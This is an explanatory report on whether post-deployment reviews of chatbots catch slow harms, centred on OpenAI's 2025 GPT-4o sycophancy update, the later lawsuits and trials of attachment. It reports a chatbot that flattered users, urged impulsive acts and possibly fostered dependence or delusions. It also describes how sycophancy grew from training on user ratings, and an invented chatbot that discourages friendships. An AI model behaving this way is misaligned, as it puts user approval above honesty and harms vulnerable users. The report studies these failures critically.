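# Post-deployment review cycles for AI systems and whether they catch harms that emerge slowly

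## What is a post-deployment review cycle, and what is a slow harm?

A post-deployment review cycle is a repeated process in which someone examines evidence about an AI system already in use and decides whether to keep it, change it or withdraw it. Chatbot developers need such cycles because they keep changing their products after launch, often every few weeks, and because tests before launch cannot reproduce everything people will do with a system. A slow harm is one that appears, or can be distinguished from chance, only after weeks or months of use. Suspected examples include emotional dependence on a chatbot and the gradual strengthening of a delusion in someone who discusses it with a chatbot every night.

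*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation as monitoring. A review adds a decision, so a company can log conversations for years and still have no review cycle if nobody has the task of reading the results and the authority to act on them. The report draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and on 87 papers, and it lists how often to monitor as an open question. Meanwhile, developers have borrowed their schedules from software engineering, where teams monitored live systems long before generative AI.

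### The software practices behind the cycle

A sprint is a fixed period of work, one month at most and typically two weeks, in which a team builds a usable piece of a product. The term comes from Scrum, a method of organising software teams. The *Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) describes two meetings that close each sprint. In the sprint review, the team shows its results to the people with a stake in the product, and together they decide what to do next. In the retrospective, the team examines how it worked, including its tools, its processes and the assumptions that led it astray. For a one-month sprint, the review lasts at most four hours and the retrospective at most three. Work does not have to pass the sprint review before release.

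Both meetings assume that the consequences of the work are visible by the time people discuss it. The guide states, "Only what has already happened may be used for forward-looking decision making." This rule sensibly guards against wishful planning when a team is choosing its next feature. But if it were applied literally to harms, a harm expected in the fourth month would be left off the agenda in the second week.

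A staged rollout, or canary release, limits the damage from a bad change. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in the company's workbook on running reliable services, describes the procedure. Engineers send a small share of traffic to the new version (the canary), leave the rest on the old one (the control) and compare the two. They widen the release if the error rates are close and stop it if the canary's is too far from the control's. In the chapter's example, a faulty version fails 20 percent of requests, but only 5 percent of traffic reaches it, so the error rate across the whole service is 1 percent.

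An A/B test uses the same kind of split to compare two versions on a chosen measure, such as the share of users who return the next day. It depends on the measure changing during the test and on the two groups staying separate. Separation is hard to keep even in simple services. Google describes a case in which a canary's response changes the user's next request, which then goes to the control. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations makes this problem worse, since one version may inherit months of exchanges with another.

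If the new version turns out to be bad, engineers roll it back. *Canary Release*, an article on the website of the software developer Martin Fowler, explains that they reroute users to the old version until they have fixed the problem. This works when restoring the old software also restores the old situation, as it does for a crashed web page. But if a user stopped seeing friends during the spring, reinstating the version from February does not bring those friends back.

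Teams that use these practices expect faults, but they assume the faults will appear soon after release. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, wrote that Google assumes every new release may contain bugs, because some surface only when the code is running in production. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time. A team that follows this advice and releases daily cannot run a canary for a week, and a team that releases twenty times a day needs much shorter ones. The same chapter warns engineers against measures that cover a longer period than the canary. For example, errors per hour is misleading in a 30-minute canary because it includes errors from before the canary began. This is good advice for server errors, but for a chatbot it excludes any measure that takes a month to change.

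According to the chapter, though, a canary for a system that processes long jobs, such as video encoding, should last at least as long as one job. If a companion chatbot's "job" is a relationship and not a single reply, its canary would have to run for several months, and no team releasing every two weeks could do that for each change.

### Four intervals that are easy to confuse

The developer of Juniper, an invented companion chatbot, releases a new version every 14 days. A safety team meets on the first of each month, so the review interval is one month. At each meeting, the team examines conversations and complaints from an observation window of the previous 90 days. Follow-up is how long the team has observed the same users since their exposure to Juniper began. On 1 April, someone who joined on 1 March has 31 days of follow-up, and someone who joined on 25 March has seven.

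A long observation window does not guarantee long follow-up. If most of Juniper's users joined last month, 90 days of logs will contain mostly short histories. If the company removes everything that links one person's sessions, it cannot follow anyone over time, however many years of logs it keeps. In *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, Skumanich and Kim (2026) argue that the effects of AI on human agency emerge over time through repeated use, but to protect privacy, their proposed monitoring framework rules out tracking individuals across sessions. The paper is conceptual and reports no trial of the framework. The framework would show Juniper's team trends for the whole user base, but not whether the people who joined in March are worse off in June.

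Suppose that the version released on 1 March is the first to discourage users from spending time with friends, and that every later version does the same. The harm takes at least ten weeks to form, so the first case occurs on 10 May. The first complaint arrives six weeks later, on 21 June. The reviews of 1 April, 1 May and 1 June therefore find no complaints. By the review of 1 July, the developer has released eight newer versions, and the 90-day window reaches back only to 2 April, so the data no longer include March, when the trait first appeared.

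Weekly meetings would have brought the discovery forward by ten days at most. A longer observation window and proper follow-up would have helped more, but they would also have taken more work. Rao and colleagues list the overhead of longitudinal tracking among the barriers to monitoring, since it may require extra logging and a longer observation window.

### Five ways a harm can be slow

Juniper's harm was slow because of its long latency, the time from a user's first exposure to the onset of harm. Friendships lapse gradually as invitations go unanswered, so a person who talks to a chatbot twice as much does not necessarily lose friends twice as fast. Adding users does not shorten the wait either, because if a company observes a million people for two weeks, each of them has still had only two weeks of exposure.

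Other harms accumulate with repeated use, so they depend more on how much someone uses a system than on how much time has passed. For example, someone who has a chatbot write every letter and do every calculation misses a little practice each time. A heavy user may get as much exposure in two weeks as a light user gets in six months, so heavy users are a natural group to check for early signs of harm.

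A rare harm may strike quickly but still be slow in another sense, because it affects so few people that establishing it can take months. Suppose a change triggers a crisis in one user in 100,000 each week. A week-long canary release with 50,000 users would produce an average of 0.5 cases, with about a 61 percent chance of none. With a million users, the average rises to ten a week. But if about 100 of those users would have had a crisis in any given week anyway, the ordinary variation from week to week is about ten (the square root of 100), which is as large as the effect. After nine weeks, there are 90 extra cases against a variation of about 30, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This calculation optimistically assumes that the team knows the background rate exactly and hears of every case.

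Harm can also build up across versions without any single release causing all of it. Suppose Juniper's developer accepts any release in which the share of flattering replies rises by no more than one percentage point over the previous version. Twenty-six releases in a year could all pass and together raise the share by 26 points. Canaries and A/B tests usually compare a release with the previous version, which would not reveal the total rise. Detecting it requires a fixed baseline, a reference measurement that stays the same across versions. Google recommends something similar for a different reason. Canary and control can change together, so engineers should also check absolute measures of whether the service is working.

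Reporting delay is the time between the start of a harm and when someone who can act on it finds out. Rao and colleagues collect several reasons why reports may come late or never. Users may find reporting too burdensome or not know that they can do it, and one workshop participant expected only unhappy people to answer pop-up surveys. They also raise the case of a harm that is spread across thousands of people and perhaps unobservable in any one of them, so that no individual has anything definite to report. Delusions can also delay reports, because a person who believes that a chatbot has revealed a great truth has no complaint to make, and the complaint may instead come from a relative months later.

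A sudden harm that someone discovers late differs from a slow harm. If an AI agent gets into a database one afternoon in June and its developer learns of it in August, all the evidence existed in June, and better logging could have exposed the harm then.

### Sycophancy and the effects of long use

Much of the worry about chatbots starts from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Suppose a user writes that he is about to leave his job to sell hand-painted phone covers and has not yet spoken to a customer. A sycophantic reply would be that he is brave and his plan is ready to launch, while a more useful one would be a question about who has offered to buy. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of sycophancy. Testers can look for this behaviour in a day's worth of replies, but finding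 out how months of such replies affect a user takes much longer.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) places that question in a wider taxonomy. It defines longitudinal effects as those that appear or grow stronger only when a person keeps using a chatbot over a long period, and sorts ten of them into four groups.

| Group | Effect | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective (feelings and relationships) | Attachment to the chatbot as if to a person | The bond strengthens as the chatbot draws on past conversations |
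| | Emotional reliance that displaces other people | It surfaces only under sustained use, as social habits shift |
| Cognitive (thinking and skill) | Loss of skills that the user hands over | Skills fade through lack of practice |
| | Over-reliance and misplaced trust | Judgement of the system's competence drifts with habit |
| Epistemic (beliefs and values) | Reinforced delusions | Risk grows with accumulated context, though brief exchanges on the same content go safely |
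| | Convergence of political, moral or ideological views | Small shifts compound over many sessions |
| | Persuasion distributed across sessions | The pressure in any one session is too thin for detectors |
| | Drift in values and goals | It is observable only as a person's life develops |
| Clinical | New or worsened mental-health problems | Onset and escalation show only along a trajectory |
| | Compulsive use | The rate and degree of use escalate |

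The paper argues for a research programme, and the evidence for the ten entries in its table is uneven. It comes from questionnaires, chat logs, simulations and a few controlled trials lasting three to twelve weeks. The sources on loss of skills include a 2008 study of people navigating with GPS. The table is therefore best read as a list of candidates. Its reasons for slowness are also almost entirely latency and accumulation, which depend on how long a person uses the system. Harms can also be slow to appear because of rarity, drift across versions and reporting delay, which depend on how many people use a product, how its developer changes it and who hears about the results. A team that used only this taxonomy might follow its users for long enough and still miss a model that became slightly more flattering with each release.

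The most practical idea in Mitchell and colleagues is the difference between a session and a trend. A session is an uninterrupted period in which a user converses with a chatbot. Someone who raises signs of mental-health trouble ten times in one session may simply be curious about the subject. Ten such mentions spread over ten weekly sessions may indicate a pattern of higher risk. The amount of text is similar in both cases, so a model or a reviewer that goes by volume and ignores the dates may treat them alike. (A single conversation can be an emergency too, and nothing in the distinction excuses a chatbot from responding to one.)

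Juniper's ten weekly sessions would span nine weeks, with at least two monthly reviews and at least four releases in that time. The safety team could recognise the trend only by linking all ten sessions to the same person, which means keeping a long record of someone's most private conversations. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each user's data before the company collects it. The noise protects users' privacy but also makes it harder to follow one person over time.

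## What did OpenAI's reviews catch and miss in GPT-4o?

OpenAI put the language model GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem of an update that made GPT-4o so sycophantic that the company withdrew the update within days, reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared the document to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The comparison suits April 2025, when a fault appeared suddenly and engineers restored the old version, but it suits the rest of GPT-4o's history less well. The model stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026, and by then OpenAI was facing a series of lawsuits over the model's alleged effects on users' mental health.

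### The update of April 2025, day by day

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. It made no announcement because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Over the weekend, staff monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

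Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This quick change reduced much of the effect while the faulty model was still running. On Monday 28 April, engineers began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The company published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on Tuesday 29 April.

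OpenAI began reversing the update three days after the rollout was complete, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The monitoring that OpenAI describes took place after the whole service had moved to the new version, so it was not a canary release. The last real chance to catch the fault while it affected few people was a small A/B test before launch.

### Why four kinds of review passed it

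Each update to GPT-4o involved new post-training, in which developers adjust a model that has already learned from a large body of text. They first train it on examples of ideal responses. Then they have it answer prompts, score the answers using several reward signals, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. A reward signal might reflect whether an answer is correct or whether users like it.

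The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

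The combined model then went through the usual checks before launch.

| Review stage | What OpenAI examined | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on sets of test tasks covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good, but the tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it at length | Some testers felt that it was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy |
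| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No launch test measured sycophancy |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, preferences between paired replies, and usage patterns | The users who tried the model seemed to like it |

OpenAI trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, then used thumbs ratings in the A/B test to help judge whether the training had worked. If people reward flattery, the training makes the model more flattering and the test counts this as an improvement. The man who wants to leave his job to sell hand-painted phone covers may well press thumbs-up when the model praises his plan, and he will not go back to change his rating when his savings run out in the autumn. Testing with more users would not have fixed this flaw, because it would have measured more precisely how much people liked the replies without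 measuring how the replies affected them.

Expert testing came closest to a warning. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers who had concerns mostly described a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these concerns against good results elsewhere and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision, though that is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how many testers had doubts, or how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless. If testers have doubts about most updates, those doubts are a poor reason to block one.

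The missing sycophancy test is harder to excuse. OpenAI already had researchers studying related problems, including emotional reliance and mirroring (reflecting a user's mood and opinions back), but it had not made their work part of the launch process. This kind of sycophancy shows up in individual replies, so a suitable test could have detected it before any user saw the update.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more closely against its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. It said it would test some updates with volunteers in an "alpha" phase and announce even subtle changes, along with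 their known limitations.

These measures address the April failure, but almost all of them operate before launch, and none commits OpenAI to checking on the same users weeks or months later. OpenAI came closer to addressing this gap in its first statement, when it admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Its remedy was to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it may not catch dependence, because someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for months.

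### What remained after the rollback

The rollback removed one update and left the rest of GPT-4o in place. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced than the one it had just withdrawn. The post-mortem includes no measurement of how sycophantic the restored version was, or of whether earlier updates had gradually made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Measuring any gradual increase would have required a fixed baseline.

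In August 2025, about three months after the rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It called such cases rare and introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a crisis line when they first mentioned suicidal intent but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that went against its safeguards.

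Testers who grade only single answers will not find this fault, but they can find it without months of follow-up by simulating a very long conversation in an afternoon. The fault may contribute to a slow harm, but detecting that harm requires a different test. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the company was developing evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These evaluations can show how a model behaves after two hundred messages, but not what has happened to a real user by that point.

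OpenAI also worked on the behaviour itself, and reported in August that GPT-5, its new default model, gave at least 25 percent fewer undesirable responses in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced further reductions after work with more than 170 mental-health experts. Even so, OpenAI wrote in 2026 that recognising risks that become clear only over time remained a difficult, long-term challenge.

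### Withdrawal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the model returned only for paying subscribers, and some of its users had become attached to it.

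OpenAI (2026) later explained that these subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company brought GPT-4o back in the same month it admitted that the model sometimes missed signs of emotional dependency. There was a reasonable case for a gradual transition, since sudden removal could distress the most attached users. But user preference had already misled OpenAI in April, and the company cannot use it to tell whether a person enjoys a warm chatbot or can no longer do without it.

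OpenAI announced the final retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative support users had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It did not mention safety as a reason. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by the end of February, so 0.1 percent could represent several hundred thousand people. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April. Software developers could still reach it through OpenAI's programming interface.

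Some users were upset by GPT-4o's retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that people were trying to build replacements, and TechRadar quoted a Reddit user who called for petitions. These reactions do not show how many users the model had harmed, if any, because people also protest the loss of things that did them no harm. They do suggest that delay makes the decision to withdraw a model harder. If a chatbot fosters dependence, every month that a developer waits for evidence gives users more time to become dependent, and withdrawing it then hurts more of them.

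### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Lawyers filed seven more suits on 6 November, three of them for living users who said ChatGPT had caused them serious psychological harm. On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California (2026) brought 12 cases together in one proceeding in its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*. OpenAI supported the petition. The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in a memorandum to the court that the first eight cases all concerned GPT-4o and harms that arose in or after April 2025.

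The litigation has grown since then. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. The same day, the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more private suits, having already brought about a dozen. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) puts the number of private suits in the dozens and mentions another suit by British Columbia. Not all of this litigation concerns GPT-4o or slow harm. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and their complaints also cover medical advice, children's data and agents that commit computer crimes.

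Several complaints describe a gradual decline. Antena 3's *Compania OpenAI a fost dată în judecată pentru omor din culpă*, a Romanian summary of New York Times reporting, gives dates for some of the November cases. Joe Ceccanti had used ChatGPT for years without trouble, but in April 2025 he became convinced that it was conscious. He had a psychotic episode in June and died by suicide in August. His wife described these events to a journalist in September and sued in November, five and seven months after the apparent onset. Allan Brooks came to believe over three weeks in May that he and ChatGPT had invented a mathematical formula that could break the internet. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in two of the October 2026 suits say ChatGPT manipulated them over several months until they developed psychosis.

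New claims about GPT-4o emerged after its retirement. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that it encouraged her to stop her medication over about 25 days. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that she died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that it had since discontinued the model.

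These reported links do not establish that ChatGPT caused any of the harm. Lawyers choose the cases they file and the messages they quote. A person who is becoming ill may use a chatbot more because of the illness, so heavy use before a crisis could be a symptom as well as a cause. Among hundreds of millions of users, many would have had a crisis in 2025 whatever software they used. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI has denied causing Adam Raine's death and attributed it at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI has also asked the public to reserve judgment while the courts establish the facts.

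The courts have so far dealt mainly with procedure. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that coordinating the cases does not address their merits. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the ruling concerned whether that suit could continue alongside one from his mother's estate. More basic questions remain open, including whether a chatbot is legally a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that these will reach appeal courts before the end of the decade.

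### Was the three-day reversal a success?

OpenAI responded quickly once the April update was live. A team that reviewed its systems monthly might have left the update running for weeks, so frequent review is valuable when a change is this abrupt.

The fault was also unusually easy to find, though. The whole service changed within two days, regular users could compare the new replies with the previous week's, and a single reply could reveal the flattery. OpenAI responded well by reversing the update, but its review had still failed. The update had passed every check before launch, and OpenAI discovered the mistake by releasing it to everyone.

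Another reading of the case is that OpenAI caught an abrupt change and missed slower effects. The sycophantic update was gone by about 29 April, so Brooks cannot have been using it in May. If GPT-4o contributed to his delusion, it was the version that OpenAI had restored as the better one, or a later version. A faster rollback would not have prevented a harm that began in May. Public discussion tends to blur the distinction between these versions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, for example, starts from an article about people whom chatbot conversations sent "spiraling" and then turns to the April update.

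It is less certain whether GPT-4o had slower effects that the reviews could have missed. Reports grew during 2025, but ChatGPT's weekly users also grew from 500 million in April to more than 700 million in August, and press coverage may have prompted more families to come forward. Neither the lawsuits nor the protests over GPT-4o's retirement can establish a rate of harm per user. OpenAI's admissions are stronger evidence because the company had little reason to exaggerate its failings, but they describe how the model behaved, not how its users fared over time.

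On balance, the second reading fits the record better, as a claim about the reviews rather than about proven injuries. OpenAI's launch checks and two days of monitoring could not have detected a delusion that took three weeks to form or a dependence that took three months, whether or not GPT-4o caused either. But some of the problems OpenAI missed were not slow to emerge. It could have tested for sycophancy and for weaker safeguards in long conversations before launch.

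When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025, it had a chance to learn more about harms that emerge slowly. Some subscribers returned to the old model while others stayed with GPT-5, so the company could have followed both groups for several months and compared their use of ChatGPT and their wellbeing. The comparison would have been imperfect, because the people who chose GPT-4o were probably already more attached to it. In its retirement announcement, OpenAI reported the share of users who still chose GPT-4o, but nothing about their wellbeing.

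## How long do chatbots' psychological harms take to appear?

Some psychological effects of chatbots appear within a single conversation, and others only after weeks of regular use. Nobody has measured how long a serious harm, such as a delusion or lasting dependence, usually takes to form. Researchers have run follow-up studies, mostly lasting three or four weeks, and OpenAI could have done the same when it brought back GPT-4o in August 2025. Two surveys ran for about a year. In a separate collection of 185 reports, people describe harm they believe a chatbot did to their mental health or that of someone close to them, but it is easy to infer more about timing from these reports than they support.

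The strongest evidence about whether chatbots cause these harms comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign people to different chatbots by chance, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the chatbots. Several trials report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A d of 0.2, which counts as small, means that a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other group about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the chatbots made no difference.

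### Effects after one conversation

One conversation with a flattering chatbot can make people less willing to consider their own role in a conflict. This finding comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), as summarized in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The second paper also cites an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which one conversation made people's political views more extreme. A developer could look for effects like these in an afternoon with volunteers.

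A chatbot can have an immediate effect on someone that leads to harm slowly. Someone who finishes a conversation convinced that his sister owes him an apology may feel differently the next day, or he may not call her for a year. Researchers who give him a questionnaire that evening cannot tell which will happen.

In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' single-conversation experiments, 592 people described a personal problem, discussed it with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, and then predicted how a conversation about it with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make the other person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both results suggest how a chatbot might gradually replace other people, although neither shows that anyone cancelled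 a conversation.

A further experiment with 1,099 people found no such harm after one conversation about a conflict. Users of the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This result differs from that of Cheng and colleagues, perhaps partly because the neutral chatbot neither agreed nor argued. The harm from sycophancy may be greater when the comparison is with a chatbot that pushes back.

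### What grew and what faded over three or four weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. They assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, all built on the same version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose situations in which the person had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because uncritical support could do the most damage there.

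Users of the sycophantic chatbot still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but by a smaller margin than users of the neutral chatbot. The difference was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19), and it emerged early and persisted for all three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of seven, compared with 5.70; d = 0.20), though they spent about as much time with others as the neutral group did. A three-week trial cannot establish whether they would withdraw from other people later. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so that result needs repeating.

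*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that varied how strongly a chatbot behaves as though it wants a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or confiding in the user. The researchers made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, using a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal calculations that can turn a trait up or down by degrees. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to the versions for four weeks, with a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday.

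In a second study, a separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a final survey a month later. An effect that needs only time to develop should appear in both groups after a month, while one that needs repeated conversations should appear only in the group that kept talking. The researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, so comparisons between the studies are weaker than comparisons between chatbot versions within each study.

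In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more than they had at first. The small lift in mood after talking to a warm version also shrank. A developer that chose between versions based on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people would like the warmer one a month later.

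Attachment grew over the same weeks. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Their ratings rose by an average of 1.9 points per week across all versions of the chatbot, and faster for warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The prospect of losing the chatbot may have caused the sadness or merely revealed an attachment that already existed. If attachment shows mainly when access is about to end, a developer that never withdraws a chatbot may not see it. OpenAI saw how strongly some users were attached to GPT-4o only when it tried to remove the model.

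The subject of the conversations mattered too. Kirk and colleagues assigned some participants to discuss personal and emotional topics and others to discuss UK policy. Reliance on the chatbot was 7.2 points higher in the emotional group in the first week and 10.1 points higher by the fourth. The gap in willingness to share personal information more than doubled, from 4.2 to 9.3 points. A one-week trial would have found both effects but underestimated their size.

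Some effects appeared only with repetition. After a month of conversations, users of warm versions scored 5.8 points higher than users of cold versions on interest in seeking AI companionship in future. In the study with a single conversation, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Belief that AI systems are actually conscious followed the same pattern, with a difference of 4.9 points after repeated use and 0.9 after one conversation. But by the end of the first week, users of warm versions already saw the chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool than users of cold versions did, and this difference then held steady.

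These results suggest that the effect depends on repeated conversations and not just on time, because a month was not enough when people had talked to the chatbot only once. They don't show whether 20 conversations in one weekend would have had the same effect as 20 spread over four weeks. Two studies of equal length can also involve very different numbers of conversations. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), participants talked to a chatbot once a week for a month, so they had about a fifth as many conversations as Kirk's participants.

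The two larger trials had opposite results on whether people feel more understood by a chatbot over time. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot, even though neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In Kirk's trial, the sense of being understood declined by 1.7 points per week, and faster with warmer versions. The trials used different models and asked different questions. They also tested different behaviour, since the sycophantic chatbot agreed with people's plans, while the warmer versions in Kirk's trial claimed to enjoy their company. A developer therefore cannot assume even the direction of such an effect from a trial of another product.

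Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 percent of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern taken from addiction research. Some people would show this pattern just because their answers normally fluctuate, so the difference between groups is more informative than the total. The researchers estimate that one extra person shows the pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the conversations are also emotional. The pattern may be a warning sign of dependence, but it is not enough to diagnose it.

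### Trials that found no harm, or some benefit

Greater attachment did not measurably harm people's emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the four weeks. They found no difference in emotional health between users of the warm and cold versions, and the margin of error was narrow enough that an average effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations is unlikely. Social health did not differ significantly either.

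People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But their emotional health was about the same as that of the single-conversation group, while people who discussed policy were slightly better off than that group. This suggests that the emotional conversations did little damage, though people may have missed a benefit they could have had from talking about something else. It would be surprising if discussing policy improved emotional health, and the comparison with the single-conversation group is across two studies and not randomised.

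Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional wellbeing between their sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one also had no significant effect on how well other people seemed to understand the participants (d = −0.08) or on their willingness to admit they might be wrong (d = 0.01).

A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), found no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships over 21 days. It randomly assigned 183 people, some of them to a companion chatbot. The analysis suggests that any such effect depends on how much a person treats the chatbot as human. The trial was too small to rule out modest effects. If it split participants evenly between two groups, a simple comparison would have had about a one-in-four chance of detecting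 a d of 0.2, the size of the change in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues reported.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. Participants used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Because every condition involved a chatbot, the trial could not compare chatbot use with no chatbot use.

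Within that trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes regardless of their assigned condition. Randomisation does least to explain this result, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but participants decided how much extra time to spend. Loneliness can lead someone to talk to a chatbot for longer, and long conversations can keep someone from seeing friends. Either process could produce the association that Fang and colleagues measured.

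*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person did, and that people underestimated how much it would help them. One of the experiments followed users for a week. A later version of the abstract adds that the companion worked better than watching YouTube videos, and describes the result as momentary reductions in loneliness after use. Someone could feel such relief every evening for a year and be no less lonely at the end of it.

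Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) tested whether daily contact with a supportive chatbot reduces loneliness over time, using contact with a randomly chosen human peer as the comparison. The human peer did better, according to the headline of beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. selfctrl's newsletter article *Can chatbots cure loneliness* reports that the experiment lasted two weeks and that its participants were first-year students. Their position is unusual because a stranger from the same university may become a friend.

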